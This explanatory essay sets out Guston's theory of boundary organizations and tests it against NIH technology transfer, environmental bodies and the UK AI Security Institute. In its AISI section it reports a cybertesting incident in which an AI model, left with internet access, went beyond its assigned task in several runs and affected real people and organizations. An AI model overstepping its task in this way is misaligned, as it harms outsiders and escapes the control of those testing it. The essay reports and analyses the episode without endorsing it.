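# Boundary organizations: David Guston's idea of bodies between science and politics, and AI safety institutes

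## What is a boundary organization, and what problem does it answer?

A boundary organization is a body that sits between science and politics, involves people from both, makes things both can use, and answers to both. The political scientist David Guston coined the term at the end of the 1990s, with American research agencies in mind. A recent example may be AI safety institutes, which are government-backed technical bodies that test advanced AI systems and advise on their risks.

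Guston's doctoral thesis, *The social contract for science* (1993), already dealt with Congress, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the boundary between politics and science. He introduced the name in February 1999 in *Stabilizing the Boundary between US Politics and Science*, which described the NIH's Office of Technology Transfer as a boundary organization and suggested that such bodies occur generally where politics and science meet. That December, researchers met at Rutgers University, where Guston then taught, to look for examples in environmental policy. They published their findings the following April as Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*. Guston's book *Between Politics and Science* (2000) placed the idea in a longer history of American science policy. In 2001 the journal Science, Technology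 & Human Values devoted a special issue to it, which opened with Guston's *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*. Later writers often credit the idea to that special issue, although it first appeared in print two years earlier.

Guston built the concept from two literatures that had little contact. Sociologists of science had studied how people draw the line between science and everything else. Economists and political scientists had a theory of what goes wrong when one party delegates a task to another who understands it better.

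### Drawing and blurring the line

Philosophers long looked for a property that sets science apart. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability, the idea that a theory is scientific only if some observation could refute it. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, instead asked how people draw the line in practice. School administrators include chemistry in the curriculum but not alchemy, and journal editors reject manuscripts as unscientific. These decisions affect scientists' funding and standing, so scientists have reason to influence them. They do this through what Gieryn calls boundary work, which means selecting certain characteristics of science and using them to distinguish it from a rival. In this way they win authority and funds, deny both to people they regard as pseudoscientists, and keep politicians out of research.

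Gieryn's main example is John Tyndall, who lectured to the public at the Royal Institution in Victorian London and saw the Church and engineering as rivals to science. Clergy led national prayers against cattle plague, cholera and the Prince of Wales's typhoid, and they credited the prayers when the prince recovered. Tyndall encouraged an experiment to compare a hospital's death rates before and after the nation prayed for it, but nobody ran it. Engineering was a rival because many Britons believed that self-taught mechanics had built the industrial revolution without help from scientists. A description of science that helped Tyndall against the Church might not help him against engineers. Scientists can present their work as empirical or theoretical, pure or applied, and Gieryn concluded that they draw the boundary of science in different places depending on the rival they face.

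Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, applied this approach to government. Her 1990 book *The Fifth Branch* examined the committees of scientists who advise American regulators. In *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, Jasanoff argues that people make the boundary between science and policy as they give advice, rather than finding it already in place. For example, in *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA*, Jasanoff (1992) described officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) who had to decide how to measure a rat's exposure to formaldehyde, or asbestos fibers in a building's air, before researchers had agreed on a method. Specialists in a laboratory science would have settled the question over some years of debate, but the EPA had to choose at once and in public, and opponents could attack its choice as policy presented as science.

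Guston took a practical finding from Jasanoff's *The Fifth Branch*: policy making became easier when scientists and officials deliberately blurred the line between the scientific and political parts of their task, and harder when they insisted on separating them cleanly. But Pohl (2008), in *From science to policy through transdisciplinary research*, notes that Jasanoff also found that the EPA's boundaries were re-established after a period of mixing, and that she judged such boundary drawing essential because decisions under uncertainty could stall without it.

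In the 2001 introduction, Guston named two dangers of blurring the line between science and politics, the politicization of science and the scientification of politics. He defined these as people in one enterprise copying the norms and practices of the other without reflection. Contact alone does not cause either, because science involves values even without politicians, and politics involves some rationality even without scientists. Some critics of the sociology of science feared something much worse, a general slide into unreason once anyone admits that the line can move. Guston thought this fear exaggerated but took seriously the underlying question of what keeps a movable line stable.

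### Things that both sides can use

*Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) gave part of an answer by studying the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley, which Annie Alexander founded in 1908. Alexander wanted to preserve a record of California's vanishing wildlife. Joseph Grinnell, the director she hired, wanted data for a theory of how changing environments drive evolution. Amateur collectors enjoyed the expeditions and cared about conservation, trappers wanted money, and the university wanted prestige. They managed to work together without ever agreeing on what the museum was for.

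According to Star and Griesemer, the work got done partly through boundary objects, which are things that two or more groups use for different purposes without having to agree on what they are for. A boundary object has to be loose enough for each group to adapt it and firm enough that all of them recognize the same thing. California was one example. The collectors' maps of the state marked trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps divided it into shaded "life zones", but both had the same outline. Star and Griesemer also distinguished three other kinds: repositories such as the specimen collection, from which anyone could take what they needed; deliberately vague general types such as the species, which describes no single animal exactly; and standard forms.

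Grinnell also set strict rules for collecting. A collector had to record the habitat and time of capture in a notebook with a fixed format, and had to bring the animal back intact. Alexander complained that she could hardly get a trapper to kill an animal without breaking its skull. The rules covered only how to collect, so an amateur could follow them without knowing evolutionary theory, and a biologist could still use the results decades later. The sociologist Joan Fujimura later used the term "standardized package" for a set of boundary objects combined with shared methods that is firm enough to change how people on each side work. Grinnell's rules come close to that, although Star and Griesemer do not use the term.

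Guston applied both concepts to science policy. A patent is a boundary object because a scientist can use it to establish priority or to earn money, and a politician can count it as evidence that research yields returns. A model agreement for joint research between government scientists and private firms is a standardized package because it can lead both parties to cooperate more often and differently.

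### Patrons who know less than researchers

The other half of Guston's concept is principal-agent theory, which describes delegation. A principal needs a task done but cannot do it, so it relies on an agent who knows more about the task. Governments are principals in this sense, and scientists are their agents. John Wesley Powell, the head of the US Geological Survey, told a congressional commission in 1884 that no law could directly control scientific work, because researchers had to keep changing the work as they went. Guston treats this testimony as an early statement of the basic fact of science policy, though Powell concluded from it, conveniently for himself, that Congress should leave scientists alone.

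The difference in knowledge creates two problems, both named in the insurance business. Adverse selection is the risk of choosing the wrong agent. The people most eager to buy health insurance tend to be those most likely to fall ill, and they know more about their health than the insurer does. Moral hazard arises after the choice, when the arrangement gives the agent a reason to misbehave and the principal cannot easily see it, as when fire insurance makes arson profitable. In research, a scientist may divert part of a grant to a more exploratory project, work carelessly, or invent results. The usual remedies are monitoring and incentives. Insurers, for example, investigate suspicious fires and charge non-smokers less.

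For decades after the Second World War, the American government used little of either. *Retiring the Social Contract for Science*, Guston's 2000 essay in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes the tacit bargain it relied on instead. Scientists would ensure integrity by policing themselves, and basic research would ensure productivity by leading to applied research, then products, then public benefit. People in Washington came to call this the social contract for science and to trace it to Vannevar Bush's 1945 report *Science, The Endless Frontier*, although Bush never used the phrase.

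Guston dates the breakdown to around 1980, when congressional committees began to look into cases of scientific fraud. Philip Handler, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, assured them that scientists handled such matters in "an effective, democratic, and self-correcting mode". Congress soon replaced trust with monitoring. It first required research institutions to have procedures for dealing with allegations, and under further pressure the NIH set up an office to oversee the investigations. Over the same period, legislators worried that publicly funded research was doing too little for a weak economy, and they began to rely on incentives instead of trust. Laws of 1980 and 1986 shifted patent rights from the government to the institutions and researchers it funded, so that they would gain from bringing inventions to market.

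The date is open to argument. Politicians had quarrelled with scientists over loyalty in the 1950s, the usefulness of basic research in the 1960s and genetic engineering in the 1970s, and some of those quarrels changed how agencies ran their programs. Guston claims that none of them undermined the assumption that integrity and productivity would come about by themselves.

### The gap and the three criteria

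Each literature lacked something the other had. Principal-agent theorists take for granted who the politicians and the scientists are, an assumption that students of boundary work reject. But students of boundary work could describe only endless negotiation over the line, and could not explain why it ever settles. Guston complained that Jasanoff described one case with too much boundary work, one with too little and one with the right amount, but did not explain how to get the amount right. Boundary objects did not help enough, because they hold only while both sides consent. Patents, for example, stop working as a boundary object if researchers stop patenting or politicians stop accepting patents as a measure of anything. Star and Griesemer listed the alternatives to such consent, which include coercion and silencing. The sociologist Kelly Moore had treated whole organizations as boundary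 objects, among them groups that let American scientists campaign on public issues while keeping their standing as scientists. But she could not explain why some of these groups lasted and others collapsed.

Guston's proposal was to look for organizations that meet three criteria, which he set out at the Rutgers workshop.

A boundary organization gives people the opportunity, and sometimes an incentive, to create and use boundary objects and standardized packages. A committee that brings scientists and officials together would therefore qualify only if it produced something each group could use for its own ends.

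A boundary organization involves people from both science and politics, and usually professionals who mediate between them. At a technology transfer office, the mediators are patent lawyers and licensing experts.

A boundary organization sits between science and politics and has a distinct line of accountability to each. Of Guston's criteria, this is the one he took from principal-agent theory, and it excludes the most organizations. Many government laboratories employ scientists and produce useful reports but answer only to a minister. Dual accountability requires a scientific principal as well as a political one, each able to judge the organization and to withhold something it needs.

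### Why two principals should make for stability

Guston argued that answering to two principals, politicians and scientists, keeps a boundary organization stable. The politicians depend on it for evidence that research serves public goals, and the scientists depend on it for resources and protection from direct interference. If it served only one of them, the other would come to see it as hostile, so it has to keep both content, which stops it from favoring either. Guston compared this to James Madison's design for the American constitution, in which competing interests check each other. Outsiders see a settled boundary between science and politics, but the organization's staff continue to argue over where it lies as they make small decisions about particular cases.

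Guston's answer to the question of how much blurring is too much is clever but indirect. He gives no measure and instead leaves the decision to people who will hear complaints from both sides if they get it wrong.

Boundary organizations can be confused with boundary-spanning organizations, an older idea from the sociology of organizations. A boundary-spanning organization reaches across the line between its members and outsiders, for instance by giving critics seats on its board, to gain resources and fend off external authority. A boundary organization in Guston's sense may also give outsiders seats, but it tries to balance them between science and politics, and its stability is supposed to come from answering to outside authorities rather than being insulated from them.

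It is less clear how far the stability argument holds. Guston illustrated it with the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress and kept a reputation for neutrality because it had to satisfy both Democrats and Republicans. But its two principals were political parties, so the example supports the idea that answering to two sides encourages balance, and is only weak evidence about bodies that answer to both science and politics. Having two principals may also discourage bias without guaranteeing survival, since Congress abolished the office in 1995, chiefly to show that it could cut spending.

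The argument also depends on the two pulls being roughly equal. *Nondemarcated Spaces of Knowledge-Informed Policy Making*, a critique of the concept's use in international relations, describes the politicization of science as more likely than the scientification of politics. If that is right, a body with formally equal ties to both will tend to drift toward politics. Some of the stability may also come from the country in which these organizations work. Miller (2001), in *Hybrid Management*, observed that the theory grew up around American institutions, in a country whose scientific and political institutions had long been stable. An organization that looks balanced from outside can also put strain on the people who work in it. Brandmayr (2020), in *When Boundary Organisations Fail*, a study of scientists and civil servants at L'Aquila in Italy, found that experts in such positions face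 contradictory demands, which become most acute after a decision has gone badly. The scientists then deny responsibility by saying that they never made policy, and the victims dispute this, which reopens the boundary that the organization was supposed to have settled.

For Guston, a boundary organization succeeds when it pleases both sets of principals, and its success can be taken as the stability of the boundary. This makes the claim that successful boundary organizations stabilize the boundary close to true by definition. The definition also leaves out whether the knowledge is correct and whether the public benefits. Researchers and legislators could both be delighted with a rising count of patents even if few of the inventions did anyone much good. Voters are the ultimate principals in Guston's own chain of delegation, but they are connected to the organization only through several intermediaries.

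Guston saw at least part of this in his 2000 essay, where he wrote that productive science means more than intellectual property and should contribute to social goals that may have no price. But that is a standard for judging boundary organizations from outside, and it isn't in any of the three criteria. Guston and colleagues called the Rutgers workshop a "plausibility probe", a search for organizations that fit the description. They did not set out to test whether such organizations improve the flow of usable knowledge between science and policy, and left that as a hypothesis.

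## How have boundary organizations worked in practice?

Guston developed the concept by studying a single office, the NIH's Office of Technology Transfer, and the 1999 workshop at Rutgers added cases from environmental policy. The workshop participants were looking for successful examples rather than testing the idea, so their cases show how a boundary organization can work but not how often one fails.

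### The NIH Office of Technology Transfer

Congress passed two laws in 1980 to get more commercial use out of publicly funded research. The Bayh-Dole Act let universities and small firms keep the patents on inventions they made with federal money. The Stevenson-Wydler Act required the government's own laboratories to set up offices to find uses for their research. The one at the NIH became the Office of Technology Transfer, which employed scientists, lawyers, and experts in marketing and licensing. A third law, in 1986, guaranteed government inventors a share of royalties. It also allowed their laboratories to sign cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), under which a company contributes money, staff or materials to a joint project and may negotiate for a license on any resulting invention.

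NIH scientists reported inventions to the office, whose staff could apply for a patent and look for a company to license the invention. NIH (1994), a volume of reports from two advisory panels, gives typical terms. A company might pay 15 to 30 percent of sales for a research reagent and 3 to 8 percent for an early-stage drug that still needed a lot of work. Royalties on sales usually began five to seven years after the license. According to NIH's *A Plan to Ensure Taxpayers' Interests are Protected* (2001), the inventor received the first $2,000 of royalties and at least 15 percent of the rest, up to $150,000 a year, and the remainder went to the inventor's institute.

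Guston notes in *Issues in Science and Technology* that patents also brought scientists laboratory resources and contacts in industry. Officials counted patents, licenses and royalties as returns on public money. NIH's *Technology Transfer Statistics* show that between fiscal years 1990 and 1999, annual patents rose from 40 to 163, licenses from 43 to 204, and royalties from $5.8 million to $44.6 million. These totals include the Food and Drug Administration and, until 1993, the Centers for Disease Control. Researchers reported only slightly more inventions in 1999 (294) than in 1990 (249), so most of the growth came from what happened to inventions after they were reported.

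Such counts can mislead the politicians who rely on them. Between January 1994 and June 1999 the NIH granted 8 licenses from CRADAs and 1,021 from other research, which made CRADAs look unproductive. The GAO, Congress's audit office, rejected the comparison because the other research had begun years or decades earlier.

The office clearly meets Guston's first two criteria. It produced patents, which are boundary objects, and a standardized package, the model CRADA, which its staff wrote after some years of negotiating each agreement separately. It also brought scientists together with professional mediators. Dual accountability is harder to establish. Congress wrote the laws governing the office, but researchers had no comparable authority over it and influenced it mainly through their freedom to avoid patents and joint projects. Guston's 1999 article nevertheless describes the office as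 an agent of both politicians and scientists. A dispute over drug prices gives this description some support.

In 1987 Burroughs Wellcome launched AZT, the first drug against HIV, at $8,000 to $10,000 per patient a year. Scientists at the National Cancer Institute, part of the NIH, had helped develop it, and the price angered Congress and the public. In 1989 the NIH's parent agency added a clause to its model CRADA and exclusive license. The clause called for a "reasonable relationship" between a product's price, the public investment in it and the public's health needs. Officials could ask a company for evidence of this relationship but could not set the price.

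About ten companies said they would not sign agreements with the clause, and some NIH scientists complained that they were losing collaborators and research materials because of it. The Consumer Federation of America wanted a stronger clause, since taxpayers who had funded a drug would otherwise pay for it twice. A coalition of cancer survivors wanted no clause at all, fearing that fewer companies would develop new drugs. The second of the two panels that reviewed the matter in 1994 found no fall in the number of CRADAs and could not agree on a single course of action. NIH removed the clause the following year, saying it had driven companies away "without providing an offsetting benefit to the public".

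In 2001 NIH told Congress that the panels had recommended removing the clause, though their reports had not gone that far, and cited a later rebound in CRADAs as evidence that the clause had done harm. Total CRADAs rose from 32 in 1995 to 153 in 1997, but 121 of the 1997 agreements were for research materials, a type that NIH counted separately only from 1996. There were 32 standard CRADAs in both years and 48 by 1999, so the clause may have had some effect, but a much smaller one than the totals suggest. *The number of standard and material CRADAs executed by the NIH* (Love 2021), a briefing for an advocacy group, argues that the size of the effect matters more than whether it exists, and that NIH sometimes has enough leverage to obtain a lower price.

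Guston does not mention the clause in the 2000 essay or the workshop report, although it bears on the claim that a boundary organization can satisfy both sides. Congress wanted companies to develop NIH inventions and patients to be able to afford the results. The office could pursue the first aim while pleasing researchers, but when affordability got in the way, the NIH gave it up. The office was not directly accountable to patients, who depended on Congress to press their case.

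Guston's other example is the Office of Research Integrity in the Department of Health and Human Services, which succeeded the office that the NIH had set up to oversee investigations of scientific misconduct. Its staff includes lawyers and educators as well as scientists, and it also studies what happens to whistleblowers and people falsely accused. Guston argues that it reassures politicians about researchers' conduct and protects researchers from direct political meddling. Its boundary object is less obvious, unless the findings of its investigations count as one.

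### Air pollution and groundwater

The Health Effects Institute grew out of hostility between the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and American carmakers. The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act required the EPA to ban any new vehicle or part that threatened public health, and required manufacturers to show that their products did not. The companies therefore had to produce research that the EPA had little reason to trust. Charles Powers, an executive at the engine maker Cummins, and Michael Walsh, an EPA official, persuaded both sides to pay for an independent institute instead. Guston and colleagues report that each side contributed about $3 million a year, and that the budget stayed near $6 million for two decades, largely because the founding agreement did not provide for increases.

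The sponsors approve appointments to the institute's board, which then acts independently of them. The board's first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor, and the presidents of Stanford University and Bell Labs joined him. One committee of scientists chooses the studies and supervises the researchers, whose contracts let the institute shape and audit their work. A separate committee reviews each finished study and publishes its criticism together with the researchers' report.

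The National Academy of Sciences reviewed the institute in 1993 and found that its research was of high quality but not relevant or timely enough. The Academy recommended that the institute improve relations with its sponsors, broaden its leadership, find funders outside the car industry, and insist less on equal contributions. The institute then enlarged its board, added sponsors and began to reanalyze existing data. The advice about equal contributions is awkward for Guston's theory, because equal funding was the most visible sign of the balance that is supposed to keep such a body stable.

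The institute also fits the definition less neatly than it first appears. Its two funders are a regulator and the industry it regulates, and scientists take part through the committees rather than as a principal. Powers told the workshop that environmental groups, local communities and the car workers' union also had to be involved, and that the institute took a long time to learn this. He also said that a boundary organization must put competent truth-seeking above its own survival, which is a stricter standard than Guston's test of pleasing both principals. This account comes from people close to the case, since Powers had helped to create the institute and Terry Keating, who presented it, worked at the EPA.

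David Cash, then a doctoral student at Harvard, brought the most detailed evidence to the workshop. On the High Plains, he studied agricultural extension, the system through which American state colleges advise farmers. The aquifer beneath the region spans parts of eight states and refills slowly, and the area of farmland irrigated with groundwater there grew almost sevenfold between 1949 and 1990. He interviewed more than 80 scientists, officials, extension agents and farmers, surveyed 220 county agents, and gathered data on water and irrigation from nine counties in Nebraska, Kansas and Texas.

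These county agents come closer to having two real principals than anyone else in the workshop's cases. The state college employs them, but an elected county committee helps set their priorities and can recommend that the college hire or fire them. The agents also helped farmers and scientists build models of crops, groundwater and farm economics. Farmers made sure the inputs were realistic and the outputs useful, and scientists contributed the underlying research. As with any boundary object, people with different interests could then accept a model's basic features and still use it for their own purposes.

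Cash hypothesized that such arrangements lead to more effective management, and concluded that the case supported this. But the evidence in the workshop report is mainly about communication. Extension agents talked often with farmers and with scientists at nearby research stations and the state college, and they helped new water districts reach federal researchers. In the report, Cash did not show that farmers pumped less water or compare these counties with places that had no extension service. The study is good evidence that extension fits Guston's description, but it provides little evidence about whether organizations that fit it help protect aquifers.

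William Clark, who directed the Harvard project behind much of this research, noticed that the cases involved different problems. The EPA and the carmakers each wanted to bring their own facts to a dispute, but they needed some that both would accept. A farmer has to decide whether to trust the state college's advice, and may lose a lot of money if it is wrong. Clark treated choosing which research society should support as a third problem, and the technology transfer office deals mostly with that one. An organization that handles one of these problems well may offer few lessons for organizations facing the others.

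Two further cases showed how much the technology transfer office had depended on favorable conditions. Its boundary objects, patents and licenses, already existed when it opened, whereas the International Research Institute for Climate Prediction, which issues seasonal forecasts, had to invent new ones for each project. Hydroelectric managers in Brazil, for example, risk having to buy water at high prices if they keep too little behind a dam, but heavy rain could flood nearby property if they keep too much. Forecasts could help them only if someone connected the climate model to the managers' reservoir model, and many places had no local model.

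Accountability caused problems for Sea Grant, a federal program that funds coastal research and advice through universities. Its staff in Hawaii taught teachers about climate change until the national office changed its education priorities. Staff also said they did little on sea-level rise where no one locally had asked for it. Susanne Moser, who presented the case, suggested that Sea Grant's obligations to Congress and its national office might limit how well it could work as a boundary organization.

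### Criticisms of the model

Guston's theory holds that principals sustain a boundary organization because they depend on it. The history of the Office of Technology Assessment, where Guston once worked, counts against this. Its staff worked through partisan differences within each study so that either party, or any of several committees, could use the result. But Congress closed the office in 1995 when it was looking for spending to cut, so evidently too few members thought they depended on it.

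Clark Miller raised a more basic objection, based on the international climate negotiations. The 1992 UN climate convention created a Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice, whose members are government representatives with relevant expertise. According to Miller's contribution to Guston and colleagues, these delegates behaved more like a legislative subcommittee, which asks others for advice, judges it and passes its judgment on to the full assembly. They mostly did not give expert advice themselves.

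Much of their work concerned how to count greenhouse gas emissions. Decisions about which emissions countries must measure, and how, mix technical judgments with values. Miller called such mixtures hybrids and proposed the term "hybrid management" for dealing with them. Delegates helped create the hybrids by negotiating standards that experts and governments could both accept. They also took scientific claims apart to expose hidden assumptions, which was easier because any country could hold up a decision that required consensus. They settled which institution should decide what. Finally, they tried to make the results credible to very different audiences, for instance by letting each country choose its methods but asking it to compare them openly with default standards.

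Miller concluded that Guston's model was too simple. The model places one boundary between two fairly uniform worlds, but the climate negotiations had shifting boundaries among expert communities, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, national governments, the advisory body and the full conference of the parties. Each of these groups mixed science and politics in its own way. Miller also thought that the model made boundary organizations look too weak. Guston stresses that they depend on the approval of scientists and politicians, but the advisory body could also influence how both groups worked.

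Guston could accept part of this, because he has always described the boundary as something that an organization's staff keep renegotiating. Clark made a similar concession at the workshop, warning that the word "organization" draws attention to structure and away from process. A more direct reply is that the climate body may not be a boundary organization, because its members all represent governments and it has no clear scientific principal. This would save the definition but exclude a body that the workshop had chosen as a candidate. Miller's alternative describes the tasks well, but it does not specify whom the people doing them should answer to, and almost any committee that handles technical questions could qualify.

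Clark's own research gives one reason to agree with the international relations scholars who think that the model fits international bodies poorly and that politicization is the more likely danger there. In UN negotiations over the ozone layer, delegates tended to assume that scientific information served the interests of the country that produced it. The political side of an international body includes many governments that distrust one another's experts, and balancing science and politics does not settle the disputes between them. Clark thought that organizations needed outside reviewers to check whether one principal had "stolen the agenda". Such reviewers would help, but the need for them partly supports the critics, because in Guston's account the two principals restrain each other.

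### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

At the end of the workshop, Clark asked what made people willing to keep working with a boundary organization, and said that the terms "credibility", "relevance" and "legitimacy" needed better definitions. Cash, Clark, Guston and five colleagues defined them in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003), replacing "relevance" with "salience". Information is credible if its users find it technically sound, salient if it bears on a decision they face, and legitimate if they believe its producers treated differing interests and views fairly. The paper argues that science is more likely to influence action when organizations attend to all three at once, by keeping communication open in both directions, translating between experts and users, and mediating their conflicts. It also warns that trying to improve one quality can damage another.

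This partly answers Miller, because it describes work that several institutions can share across more than one boundary. It also explains some of the earlier cases better than the three criteria do. The Health Effects Institute protected its credibility by keeping its sponsors at a distance, and that distance may be one reason its research lacked relevance. The NIH made its agreements more attractive to companies by dropping the pricing clause, but this gave consumer groups a reason to think it had not treated taxpayers fairly.

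The framework lets critics examine more than whether the two principals are satisfied, but it still relies on users' opinions of the information. A farmer can consider a forecast sound, relevant and fair, plant according to it, and lose the crop because the forecast was wrong.

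## Do AI safety institutes answer to both science and politics?

Rishi Sunak founded the first AI safety institute in November 2023, when he was British prime minister. It is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan. In November 2024 a group of institutes formed an international network to compare methods and run joint tests.

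No published study appears to apply Guston's three criteria to any of these institutes, so this assessment is new. It concentrates on AISI, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI is best known for pre-deployment testing, in which developers let it examine a model before release. They do so voluntarily, because AISI has no legal power to demand a model.

### Reports and testing tools

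AISI's evaluation reports are boundary objects, as one from August 2026 illustrates. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, which was their normal practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task and affected real people and organizations. In October, AISI published a further report and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which used the episode to study the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intend. AISI could use the same episode to warn officials about AI agents and to correct its own procedures, and it no longer leaves internet access on as standard.

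The August report contained unwelcome news about a company whose cooperation AISI needs, and it exposed a weakness in AISI's own testing. The report is some evidence that dependence on developers has not kept AISI quiet, though AISI would have struggled to defend silence once outsiders had been affected.

AISI first published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which is for a wider readership, in December 2025. It pools results from many models to show how quickly abilities such as hacking are improving. Ministers can use it to decide which threats to spend money on, and researchers can compare its results with their own, although AISI keeps some of its most sensitive tests private.

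Inspect, AISI's free testing software, is closer to a standardized package. A tester uses it to give a model a task and tools such as a command line, and to score the result. The tester can then run the same test on another company's model. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. Officials mostly see only the scores, but the NIH's model research agreement had the same limitation. Scientists and companies worked under it, while legislators looked at the totals. AISI therefore meets the first criterion about as well as Guston's example did.

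### Scientists and political advisers

AISI easily meets the second criterion, involving people from both sides. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist there, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Christopher Summerfield joined as a research director from Oxford, where he studied cognitive neuroscience. Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's two directors, came from politics and had advised Sunak on AI.

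Jade Leung has worked on the scientific and political sides at once, as AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. She decided to step back from both full-time jobs for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced in September that she would become AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

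Guston would probably recognize Leung as a mediator, someone who can explain test results to ministers and ministers' needs to researchers. But when the same person helps lead the testing body and advises the government on how to respond to the results, outsiders may struggle to tell scientific findings from policy. A boundary organization can tolerate some blurring, but in Guston's theory it needs a scientific principal who will object when it goes too far.

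### Who can hold AISI to account

The British government holds almost all the formal power over AISI. It provides the money, announces the senior appointments and decides the institute's purpose. Scientists have no comparable authority. The taskforce that became AISI had an advisory board whose members included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, but such advisers cannot dismiss a director or block a budget.

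On this evidence, AISI is an ordinary government agent with scientific staff. Ministers delegate a task they cannot do themselves, and can change the task or the leadership if they dislike the results. Outside researchers can criticize AISI's papers or turn down its jobs, but they could do the same with any government laboratory.

The developers are arguably a second principal, however, because AISI cannot do its best-known work without them. Guston counted NIH researchers as a principal even though they could do little more than decline to take part. By that standard the developers should count too, since they can withhold their models. They also benefit from cooperating, because AISI gives them specialist testing and lets them tell customers that someone outside the company has examined the model.

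This second side, though, is a few companies rather than a scientific community. The companies employ many leading AI researchers, who do not always agree with them. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who trained new models at Anthropic and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Researchers may want more outside testing than their employers do, but the employers decide whether AISI gets a model.

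The Health Effects Institute also had companies as its second sponsor, but the carmakers paid half of its budget, and independent committees of scientists controlled the research. AI developers do not delegate a task to AISI in this way. AISI depends on them but is not accountable to them in Guston's sense, so the first reading fits his definition better, though the second reading is more useful for predicting when AISI will run into trouble.

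### New names and new remits

Britain and the United States have both renamed their AI safety institutes, and in each case politicians used the new name to change the institute's purpose.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name. His department said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said the institute's work would not change. That may have been largely true of its laboratory work, since AISI had studied weapons and hacking from the start. But the announcement moved the boundary between science and politics, because ministers used it to tell researchers which harms they wanted the institute to examine.

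The American change went further. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He argued that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that the new center would help American companies innovate while keeping their systems secure. CAISI was to develop voluntary standards, test models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and assess foreign AI systems. The Commerce Department also wanted the center's technical experts to take on a political task, guarding American companies against burdensome regulation by other governments.

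The international network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025. Such changes do not prove that officials altered any particular test result, but politicians can influence a research body just by choosing which questions it studies. A strong scientific principal might have contested that choice.

### The access dispute of 2026

Access problems began before the White House's request became public. In June 2026 the US government temporarily barred foreign users from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Jones, the Commerce Department was concerned that users could get around the models' safeguards. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and gave it only to American organizations. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that this was the first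 time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to give more foreign partners access. OpenAI let AISI test its Astra model the same week.

Three more models came out on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them, and that it had followed this policy with every new frontier model "because they’re American companies". A British official confirmed Politico's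 report to Bloomberg the next day, while Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

The official's description of a settled policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's test of Astra earlier that month, unless American agencies had already finished with that model. It is also unclear whether the request was legally binding. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, calls it an order, but the other press accounts describe only a request.

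On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. According to Butcher's summary of the story, AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, lobbied privately. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) notes that neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately responded to Reuters. But the next day, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest models after work with developers and the US government.

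Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. AISI had already lacked Mythos 5.1 since the start of September, so it probably lost access to that model for longer.

The quick recovery is good evidence that British ministers wanted AISI to keep its access, but weak evidence that dual accountability protected it. The British government valued AISI enough to lobby for it, whereas Congress had let the Office of Technology Assessment close. But Guston expected stability to come from two principals who restrain each other, and that did not happen here. A foreign government interfered with AISI's supply of models, and a British minister persuaded it to stop. Scientists had no formal part in either decision. The companies may have wanted AISI's tests to continue, but at least one had already withheld a model, and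 both also had to consider their own government.

### The American center in late 2026

The American institute began within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government* describes the institute's first agreements, signed in 2024, which gave it access to models before and after release.

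In the first half of 2026 the center seemed to be gaining influence. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements in May with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The next month, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), a House committee approved a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte that would establish the center in law.

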